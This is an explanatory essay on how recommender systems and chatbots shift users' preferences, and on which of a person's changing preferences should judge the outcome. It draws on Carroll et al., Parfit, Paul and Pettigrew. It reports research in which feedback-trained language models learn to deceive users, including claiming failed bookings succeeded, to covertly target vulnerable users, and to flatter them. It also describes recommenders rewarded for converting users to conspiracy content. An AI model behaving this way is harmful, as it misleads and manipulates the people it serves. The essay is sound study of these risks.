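The definition covers good influence as well as bad, so an effective mathematics tutor has influence too. It also distinguishes influence from change. If Ruth would have come to like before-and-after clips anyway, because her sister kept sending them, the feed did not influence that taste. If she would have grown bored with them by April but the feed kept her interested, the feed influenced her taste even though it stayed the same.

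What counts as inaction is often unclear. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list several candidates for the absence of a recommender: random recommendations, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. The choice can reverse the conclusion, so Ruth's ranking may have pushed her towards fast clips compared with a chronological feed, but towards furniture compared with no app, if she would otherwise have spent the evenings on a phone game. The first comparison helps a company choose between rankings, and the second helps Ruth decide whether to keep the app.

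### Why changing users can pay

A system trained to maximise approval can learn any reliable way of raising it, which may include changing the people who give it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or people who hold them strongly may engage more than people with mild tastes. A recommender that has learned to plan ahead can score better by first moving users towards those preferences.

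The 2024 paper illustrates this with a man called Bob and a system that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes such content and scores his first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the totals are as follows.

| Steps of conspiracy content | Total, scored by Bob at each step | Total, scored by Bob's original preferences |
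|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

If a system adds up Bob's approval as he gives it, converting him breaks even after two steps and gains from the third onwards. The best policy over any horizon longer than two steps is therefore to convert him, even though every step makes the outcome worse by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the cumulative results of its actions, have roughly this objective. Such training usually counts each click when it happens, so it relies on the user's preferences at that time. Whether to judge the result by Bob's original or later preferences is a separate, philosophical question.

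The paper also proves a general result for a simple class of cases. A person has two possible sets of preferences, and one action permanently switches the person from the first to the second. If the average approval per step after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough, because the loss of approval happens once and the gain recurs. For example, if the switch loses 1,000 points of approval and then adds one point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps. A stronger initial objection only increases the number of steps needed before influencing the person becomes worthwhile.

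A short horizon excludes the later gains in the theorem, which prevents some kinds of influence, including any that takes more steps than the system plans for. But it can also exclude later losses, as the paper shows with clickbait. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misleading title scores 3 the first time and an honest one scores 2. After one misleading title, the user stops trusting the feed, and everything on it scores 1. A system that plans one step ahead picks the misleading title. Over five steps, clickbait scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and honest titles score 10, so a system that plans five steps ahead avoids clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

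Lengthening the horizon therefore discourages influence that users come to resent but encourages influence that they come to like, so it doesn't protect Bob, who is content after the first step. A company can also lengthen the horizon without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that engineers repeatedly retrain and adjust even short-horizon systems, and that keeping the versions that do best for the company over several months may itself favour long-term influence.

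All of this concerns the incentive to influence users, which a system may not act on. It may have too little data to learn that influencing them helps it meet its objective, or too little effect on them to change what they want.

### Forecasting the shift before deployment

The 2022 paper proposes that before releasing a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users because nobody can directly observe real people's preferences to check the estimates.

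Each simulated user's taste was a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users tended to drift towards tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy well, an assumption adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences.

The team generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each, using a mixture of recommenders, and trained a neural network on three quarters of them. The network estimated a user's current preferences from the items the user had seen and picked so far. Because the training data did not include the true preferences, the team used an assumed rule of choice to convert each estimate into a prediction of the user's next pick, and trained the network until its predictions fitted the picks in the data. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the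 team had the network simulate a pick, added it to the history, and repeated this. The estimates were almost as good as those of a method that was given an exact description of how users' preferences changed. They remained reasonably accurate when the assumed rule of choice was somewhat wrong.

Forecasting a shift in preferences does not establish whether it is acceptable. To avoid needing a full theory of good and bad shifts, the team defined a "trust region" around two sets of preferences that it considered fairly safe: the user's initial preferences and those the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. It judged each item by how valuable it would be to someone with these reference preferences.

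Suppose that by June Ruth values a before-and-after clip at 6, but she would have valued it at only 2 in January, and at only 2 if she had spent the six months watching random videos. She would value a repair show at 5 in all three cases. Ordinary training picks the clip, because 6 is more than 5. The penalised version adds the three values with equal weight and picks the repair show, by 15 to 10.

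The team trained short-horizon and long-horizon recommenders, each with and without the penalty. The results below are average totals over a simulated history for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
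| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into a narrow range, where they chose items they would have found worthless at the start. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept users much closer to both references and reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30%.

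The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their improvement on it is less impressive than it looks. A more demanding test used the learned network in place of the simulated users during training, as a company would have to do. The penalised long-horizon recommender still reached a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 without the penalty. A company relying on the network's estimates would have ranked the two correctly, but it would have put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

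Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they say real platforms may differ. Real tastes also depend on much more than what people expect a feed to show them. The method is cautious by design, so it can also discourage good changes. For example, if random videos would never have introduced Ruth to steam-bending, the penalty counts against a feed that led her to love it.

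### Experiments on displayed ratings

Some evidence of influence comes from randomised experiments with real people. Adomavicius and colleagues review a series of studies, many of them their own, in which researchers raised or lowered the predicted rating that participants saw. On a five-star scale, moving the prediction by one star moved the average participant's own rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared for films, television shows, songs and jokes, even when people gave their rating right after watching.

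Because the researchers assigned the predictions, the design provides its own baseline, and the displayed number must have caused the difference. The number may have changed what people reported more than what they felt. In another experiment, however, participants had to sample songs before naming a price for them, and one extra star in the displayed rating raised the price they would pay by almost 20%. The rating therefore affected decisions about money as well as survey answers.

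The bias also makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ruth would give a film 3 stars after seeing an accurate prediction, but the site predicts 4. She would then give it about 3.35 on average. The site records an error of 0.65 stars when its real error was 1, and the inflated rating goes into the next round of training.

Adomavicius and colleagues report that none of seven display designs removed the bias, though graphical displays reduced it compared with numbers. Lists of top recommendations without ratings had no discernible effect on what people said afterwards, which is reassuring for feeds like Ruth's, since they usually show no predicted rating. These experiments do not establish a lasting change of taste, because most measured responses straight away and few followed people for days or weeks.

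### Audits that change the inputs

Another approach is to test the recommender instead of the person. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that a narrow feed can have several causes. Someone who watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests other things, will get a feed full of dogs, which may be just what they want. To find out what the algorithm contributes, an auditor has to change its inputs and see how its output changes.

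The procedure has three steps. The auditor decides which changes to allow, either in one user's history or in the data from other users. The auditor then runs the system on the altered data and records the next recommendation. Finally, a formula turns the results into a score. Akpinar and colleagues describe two such scores:

- Reachability is the highest probability of getting a particular item that a user can achieve by changing at most B entries in their own history.
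- Stability concerns the largest change in a user's recommendations that can result when at most B other users change their data.

A joinery documentary would be practically out of Ruth's reach if re-rating five videos, whichever she chose, never raised her chance of seeing it above 1%. If it vanished from her feed because five strangers changed their ratings, her recommendations would be unstable.

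Both scores cover a single step, but users and recommenders respond to each other many times. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the scores to changes that users make over a longer period. It compares a standard recommender based on matrix factorisation, which represents users and items as lists of numbers, with one based on a recurrent neural network, which takes the order of events into account. The matrix factorisation recommender was easier for users to steer but more sensitive to what other people did.

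An outside auditor can rarely retrain a company's model on altered data, so the full procedure usually needs the company's cooperation. Outsiders can do part of it by creating fake accounts and varying their behaviour. Because a fake account has no tastes to change, these audits examine how recommendations respond to behaviour but not the effect of recommendations on people. They can show that Ruth would have trouble getting out of a category, but not that the feed put her there.

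### The barrier to exit

Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure called the barrier to exit, which uses only a record of ratings. They intend it as a rough measure of how much effort users must make before a system detects that their preferences have changed. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to book ratings on Amazon from 1998 to 2018.

For each user, category and period, Rystrøm first calculated a revealed preference:

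preference for a category = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × the user's rating)

The sum covers the books that the user rated in that period. The upper and lower thresholds of the user's normal range are two standard deviations above and below a moving average of recent values. A user whose preference drops from above the upper threshold to below the lower one counts as having changed preferences. The barrier to exit is the sum of all the values between the thresholds during that drop.

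Suppose Ruth's preference for thrillers rises above her upper threshold, then takes the values 4, 3 and 3, and then drops below her lower threshold. Her barrier is the sum of the values in between, which is 10. If the only value in between had been a 3, her barrier would have been 3. On this measure, a longer series of middling values means that leaving the category took more effort.

The data contained about 51 million ratings from some 15 million people. After adjusting for differences between users and categories, and for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the two decades. The trend was far too regular to be due to chance.

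It is much less clear that Amazon's recommender caused the trend. The measure does not use the recommendations, and the study had no comparison group of readers who did not receive them. Someone who slowly lost interest in thrillers while borrowing books from a library would also have a high barrier. Changes in who wrote reviews, or in what they reviewed, could also have produced the trend. Amazon's recommendations probably depend mainly on browsing and purchases, which the data did not include. The data also had few observations from the early years.

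The measure also applies only to people who rated many books and whose ratings crossed both thresholds, about 50,000 users, or well under 1% of the total. The analysis would miss the most serious cases, people whom a recommender had kept in one category for good. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun" and calls for measures that cover nearly all users.

### When influence becomes manipulation

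Even proof that a feed changed a user's tastes would not show that it manipulated the user. Carroll and colleagues (2023) organise the proposed definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find difficulties with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. This is the easiest criterion for manipulation to study, because researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user's state of mind. But a system may not act on its incentive, and one without an incentive could behave manipulatively by accident.

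Requiring intent excludes accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, a definition that does not attribute a mind to it. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Researchers have not agreed on a test, however, and strictly requiring intent might excuse a feed that changes millions of people's tastes just by repeatedly predicting their next click.

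Covertness is the most common criterion of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards a hidden objective. People cannot consent to influence they don't know about, and they may fail to resist it. But it is hard to decide what users must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. Hardly anyone understands how a feed ranks its posts, so a broad definition would cover nearly all recommendation, while under a narrow one a line in the terms of service might be enough to make it open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

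Carroll and colleagues think that influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. On their account, people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Autoplay doesn't fit this scheme well. Ruth may know that it is there to keep her watching, wish that it didn't work, and keep watching anyway. Nothing is hidden from her, and coercion seems the wrong word too, because she can close the app at any time. A definition of manipulation based on exploiting weaknesses in a person's judgement would include her case.

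Harm is the criterion for manipulation that matters most to a welfare assessment, and the hardest to apply neutrally. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people seldom change a default. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their reasoning. To avoid such disputes, some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence on users as manipulation. But a program that chooses mathematics exercises to change what students believe about mathematics would then count as manipulative, even though changing those beliefs is its purpose.

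Whether the influence was manipulative may matter less for Ruth's welfare than it first appears, since open and unintended influence can also leave her worse off, and a manipulative app could leave her better off. Manipulation is mainly relevant to whether the company wronged her and whether the law should step in.

### What approval training does to chatbots

Training chatbots on users' approval creates the same incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings: conversations about personal problems, help with bookings, advice on risky decisions, and political questions. The model had already had safety training and at first almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to endorse harmful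 wishes, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, leave out the drawbacks of bad decisions, and agree with extreme political views.

In a further experiment, only some users in the personal conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them from background information and treat them differently, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The problem would barely show in an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed it. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, and using another model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

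The feedback came from language models, not people. Williams and colleagues also wrote gullibility or dependence into the susceptible users' backgrounds, which may have made them easier to identify than such people are in real life. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known commercial case. In a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the update had weakened the influence of the model's primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, as a longer horizon does with clickbait, but not with a user who, like Bob, comes to prefer what the system has been doing.

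How strongly people prefer agreeable replies from chatbots depends a good deal on whom a company asks and how, which complicates the idea that chatbots flatter people because people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgements about pairs of replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Where the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong, the gap ranged from +23.4 points in votes by visitors to an open website to −2.3 in a project that recruited people in five countries to study diverse values.

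Even a weak average preference for sycophantic replies can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are more common among the highest-scoring replies than among replies overall. For example, if 20% of a model's replies flatter the user but 40% of its top-scoring replies do, training that favours the top-scoring replies will roughly double the rate of flattery.

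Part of the behaviour comes from earlier in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text, to release. Models at the initial stage already shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objected came mostly from later training. Every model that had been through that later training did this, even when the objection contained no argument.

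Personalisation after release further increases models' inappropriate agreement with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same messages with and without a profile of the user. Placing a matching profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised the rate, even if the conversation came from someone else. A long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered the rate slightly.

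A chatbot with memory could therefore form a loop much like the feed's. If Ruth says sanding is a waste of time, the chatbot could store this and agree with her more readily, and she could return with a firmer opinion for it to store. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only the chatbot's part in this loop, using messages written in advance. Testing whether Ruth's opinion would become firmer requires studies of people who use chatbots over weeks or months.

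## Which of a person's changing preferences should judge the result

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper on changing preferences with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it follows one of Alice's wishes and overrides the other.

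In a second version, the assistant's makers have trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than encouraging healthy habits. Alice goes back to eating badly and is sincerely content, though the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified. To say whether the assistant helped her, we have to decide which of her preferences to judge the result by. Better measurement would not settle this, because we already know what she wanted at each point. We face the same decision about Ruth if, in January, she would have disliked the evenings she enjoys in June.

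### A decision process in which the scores can change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Because the reward function never changes, there is no need to choose whose scores to use.

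Carroll and colleagues remove that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states, θ, that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T gives the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
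- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person, when in state θ, gives to a step in which action a leads from s to s′.

Alice can score any step from any state of mind. She can judge last month's salads while hungry, or tonight's burger while worried about her health. Carroll and colleagues treat the scores as whatever the best available technique would estimate from a person's feedback at the time. A craving or a false belief can change the scores as much as careful reconsideration can.

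A policy is optimal with respect to preferences θ if it has the highest expected total score when every step is scored using θ. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Bob's case, in which a feed can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, is ambiguous because he would want no conspiracy content before the change and only conspiracy content after it. Writing a single reward function that takes θ as an input does not avoid the problem, because the engineer still has to choose which θ to use.

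### Eight rules for whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing a policy and test them on small invented cases. In one, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

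In the table, R(t, θ) is the score that the person in state θ would give to step t. The person starts in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H. The best policy under each rule is the one that maximises the expected value of the rule's formula. The last three columns show the best policy when Bob starts with his original views and Diana starts out tired.

| Rule | Formula | Bob | Derek | Diana |
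|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t, θₜ) | convert | leave alone | nudge |
| Final | Σ R(t, θ_H) | convert | push | nudge |
| Initial | Σ R(t, θ₀) | leave alone | push | leave alone |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R(t, θ) | leave alone | push | leave alone |
| Constrained | Σ R(t, θₜ), with the same probabilities for θ₀, θ₁, … as under inaction | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
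| Myopic | R(t, θₜ), one step at a time | leave alone | push | leave alone |
| Privileged | Σ R(t, θ*), for one chosen θ* | depends on θ* | depends on θ* | depends on θ* |
| Unambiguously desirable | at least as good as inaction for every θ | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it. Bob's conversion counts against this rule, and another of the paper's examples counts against it more strongly, because there the rule overrides a preference the user always holds. Suppose a user can be calm or excited (the story is invented, but the numbers are from the paper). The user scores being left alone at 5 and being stirred up at 0 when calm, and at 25 and 20 when excited. In both moods, the user prefers to be left alone. But stirring the user up brings on the excited mood, in which both scores are higher.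 Over five steps, starting calm, the total is 25 if the user is left alone throughout, and 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85 if the user is stirred up four times and then left alone.

A hedonist might accept that result if the higher scores reflected more pleasure. But they may reflect only a habit of giving higher numbers when excited, and adding them up assumes that the person uses the same scale in both moods.

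Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand an experience better once it is over. Ruth's survey answer in June is one such measure. But the system can shape the preferences a person uses to judge the result. Converting Bob yields a net gain only from the third step under real-time reward, but after one step under final reward, because Bob then looks back on his own conversion and scores it at +100. The contented Alice would likewise approve of her assistant because it shaped the preferences she judges it by.

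According to the preference theory of well-being, satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. This seems to imply that changing people to want what they already have is as good as getting them what they want. *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* argues that the implication follows only from disputable readings of the theory. A company that measures only users' final satisfaction has in effect adopted one of those readings.

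Initial reward, which scores outcomes by the person's original preferences, can lock people into those preferences, even though it seems to remove the system's incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it later may not help, because by then he may ask it to keep encouraging them.

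Derek's case is a counterexample to the reasoning behind the rule. At the start he scores a poet's life highly, so the best policy is to push him into it and keep him there. This changes his outlook, and he then scores each step at −10. The system did not aim to change him, but it had no reason to avoid it, because his later low scores don't count toward the total. Carroll and colleagues note that the later scores in such cases can be made arbitrarily low.

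Because people change anyway, the natural-shift rule judges each step by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the system. The penalised recommenders in the previous section used random recommendations to approximate something similar. The rule still fails Derek, who would have stayed ambitious if left alone. It also leaves no room for a system to improve people beyond where they were already heading.

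The constrained rule forbids the system from influencing a person's preferences, then maximises real-time reward. This seems safe because the system cannot change the preferences used to judge it, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy left is to do nothing. A mathematics tutor or a feed that introduced anyone to a new hobby could hardly satisfy the constraint.

Under the myopic rule, the system ignores the future, so it cannot plan to change anyone. It can still favor clickbait, which gets clicks immediately. It is also hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender of the kind YouTube used in 2016, which predicted how much watch time in the session would follow from each candidate video and showed the one with the highest prediction. It chose one step at a time, but its predictions already included the effects of later steps. The company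 then retrained the model on the results and repeated the process. They prove that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon training would find. Real platforms filter and reorder their results, and their users keep changing, so it is unclear how closely they approach that policy.

Privileged reward scores everything by the preferences the person has in one chosen state, θ*, such as when rested or when fully informed, as in the informed version of the preference theory. The rule has much to recommend it if the state is the right one, but choosing that state is difficult, as the cases of Bob and Diana show. Their columns in the table match in every row because the scores and the effects of each action are the same in both cases. Yet many people would object to Bob's conversion and welcome Diana's nudge. No formula that depends only on the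 scores can support both reactions. We need some further reason to trust Diana's judgement after exercise more than Bob's after conversion, such as how the change came about or, on value-based accounts, what each of them now attends to.

### Why the most cautious rule may permit only inaction

Carroll and colleagues designed the eighth rule, which they call ParetoUD, to avoid that choice. A policy is unambiguously desirable if, for every θ in Θ,

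expected Σ R(t, θ) under the policy ≥ expected Σ R(t, θ) under inaction

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to some θ and worse according to none. The system leaves the person no worse off than they would be without it, whichever state of mind they judge from. This method doesn't require comparing scores between states of mind.

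The rule does sometimes permit action. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could talk Taylor into either. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would rather have either than stay undecided. The rule therefore permits the assistant to talk Taylor into either career, but does not determine which.

Cases like Taylor's may be rare. Inaction always passes because it is as good as itself. Any other policy has to satisfy the person in every state the system could bring about, so a system that can change someone in more ways faces more possible objections. Bob objects to the conspiracy content before his conversion, Derek objects to poetry after trying it, and Diana objects to nudges when tired. Many of the objections come from versions of a person who will never exist. If some sequence of videos could turn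 Ruth into someone who despises handicrafts, that possibility is enough to rule out the joinery documentary. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect the rule to recommend inaction in many real situations.

A case in Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) sharpens the objection. You are considering marriage, and you know that if you marry you will prefer being unmarried, and that if you don't you will prefer being married. If staying unmarried counts as inaction, ParetoUD forbids the marriage because you would regret it once married. You then stay single and wish you were married, all because of a preference you never came to have. Bykvist argues that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant to what you ought to do for your own sake. If that is right, it also counts against the natural-shift rule, which judges Ruth's months with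 the feed by the preferences she would have had without it.

### Parfit on desires that have gone

Derek's story comes from a first-person example in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He then lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now.

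We can easily ignore some past desires. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like swimming then. Parfit calls such desires conditional on their own persistence. We can plausibly also ignore desires we lost because we changed our minds about what is worth wanting. Neither reason applies to the poetry case.

Parfit uses the example of an abandoned desire to write poetry to argue against the theory that each of us has most reason to do what will best fulfil all our own desires over our whole life. If the timing of a desire makes no difference, the theory's defenders must give weight to the desire to write poetry even though the person no longer has it. If they say that past desires no longer count, they admit that timing matters, and they need a new reason for giving future desires the same weight as present ones.

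It is also hard to decide how much weight to give future desires that rest on values. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who loves risk and spontaneity expects to care about status and security in twenty years. If he gave both outlooks equal weight, he would have to count what he now believes worthless as much as what he now believes worthwhile. Parfit argues that the man should act on the values he now accepts, but allows that someone who expects to become less wise should give more weight to earlier values.

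These arguments mainly concern what a person has reason to do, whereas an assessor is asking how well the person's life has gone. Parfit separates the two questions. He says that when we judge what would be best for someone, we should not give greater weight to that person's present desires. We may still think it wrong to override those desires because we respect the person's autonomy. The assistant could therefore have good reason to order the burger for Alice even if it is bad for her.

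Dorsey's *Prudence and past selves* (2018) offers a serious reply: we can still benefit our past selves, in at least two ways, and traditional accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate this. One of Parfit's own examples lends the reply some support. Someone works for fifty years to save Venice, and after they die a flood destroys the city. Parfit finds it defensible, though not certain, that the life went less well than we had believed, because its main work was in vain. If a flood can make a past life go less well, perhaps the person's own loss of interest can too. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also doubts Parfit's case for indifference to desires we no longer care about.

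These distinctions suggest asking Ruth in January whether she wants to finish the chair only while she enjoys the work, or even if her interest fades. If she has lost interest by June, it also matters whether she decided that restoring chairs wasn't worth the trouble or just stopped thinking about it. The unfinished chair counts against the feed most clearly if her wish was unconditional and she never changed her mind.

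### Paul on choices that change the chooser

Parfit's young man at least knows what he will value. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, describes a choice made without that knowledge. Dracula offers to make you a vampire, and you have only a few moments to decide. His minions and a friend who has already joined them assure you that the life is wonderful. But they are describing it as vampires, and you cannot imagine what being one is like.

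According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a transformative experience in this framework both teaches people something they could not have imagined beforehand, such as the taste of durian, and changes them personally. Someone who tries to choose by imagining each outcome therefore lacks the information to do so, and must also decide whether to judge the outcomes by their present or future preferences. In *Transformative Experience* (2015), Paul applies the argument to ordinary decisions such as whether to start a family.

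Someone unsure about becoming a parent can look at how thousands of similar people fared instead of relying on imagination alone, and a company can do the same for a new feature. This evidence is a good answer to the problem of ignorance, but it doesn't settle whose standards to use, since satisfied parents are judging by the standards they hold after becoming parents.

Most effects of a feed are probably less dramatic than Paul's cases. In January, Ruth could imagine quite well what it would be like to enjoy fast clips. But gradual change can still be large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love. Smiling at someone or having coffee or dinner together isn't transformative, but decades later the relationship has changed what both people care about. A chatbot that someone confides in every day might change that person in a similar way,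 without presenting a choice like Dracula's.

### Pettigrew on weighing past, present and future selves

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks people can choose rationally in such cases. As Carroll and colleagues describe his proposal, the chooser takes a weighted average of how their different selves value each option. Suppose Ruth scores two ways of spending her evenings as follows (the numbers are invented).

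| | Work on the chair | Watch the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth in January | 8 | 2 |
| Ruth in June | 4 | 7 |

If w is the weight on Ruth's June preferences, the chair is worth 8(1 − w) + 4w and the clips are worth 2(1 − w) + 7w. With equal weights, the chair is worth 6 and the clips 4.5. The clips are worth more only if w is above two thirds. This at least makes the disagreement precise, because anyone who thinks the feed helped Ruth has to justify giving her June preferences that much weight.

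Carroll and colleagues think the framework is a real advance but object that the weights may change as the person does. Suppose Ruth always gives 70% of the weight to her current self. In January the chair scores 6.8 and the clips 3.5, so she plans to work on the chair. In June the clips score 5.5 and the chair 5.2, so she drops the plan, although she has applied the same principle both times. They also doubt that weights can be separated from scores. When Bob scores conspiracy content at −100, that number may already reflect how little he thinks of the person he would become. Weighting his later self separately would then count the same attitude twice. An average also needs all the scores to be on one scale, which was the weakness of real-time reward.

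Pettigrew has also proposed a simpler test, in reply to L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have corrupted that judgement, so his test requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. ParetoUD extends this test to every state a person could reach, whereas an assessor working after the fact can limit it to the states that occurred.

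Used that way, the test settles only part of Ruth's case. If she approves in both January and June of having found good furniture makers, we can be fairly confident that this part of the feed's influence helped her. If she approves of the clips only in June, their value remains in dispute. The test is cautious, and Diana's trainer would not pass it. But it relies only on views the person has really held, and the system is not judged solely by preferences it has shaped.

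### Preferences about preferences

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that studying causes alone cannot separate welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones, and that we also need to know what people think of their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they liked it.

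Ashton and Franklin distinguish this kind of regret from wanting one's preferences to change. A person can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that changed this taste would help. People also care how their preferences change. Most welcome a change that comes from learning or experience they chose, and object to one somebody else engineered without their permission.

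This approach handles Alice's case better than the eight rules do. Her first instruction was a request about a craving she expected to have, not a score for salads. If the later order comes from that craving, her meta-preference gives the assistant grounds to refuse, or at least to remind her of what she asked. If she has recovered and reconsidered, the old request no longer applies. The assistant has to find out which is true, and it could ask her. In the dynamic-reward model, a person can express a meta-preference only indirectly, through scores for the system's actions, and Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

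Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender can predict how an item will change a user's preferences, it should get the user's consent before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid certain reactions. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them, so that someone who watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether those choices reflect a lasting taste.

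The prediction is the hard part because the method in the previous section forecast preference shifts only for simulated users, and the effect of a single clip is probably too small to detect. Asking Ruth about each clip would be useless, and asking about six months of clips at once would require her to judge a change she hasn't yet experienced. It seems more workable to ask about a general direction, such as whether she minds becoming less patient with long videos.

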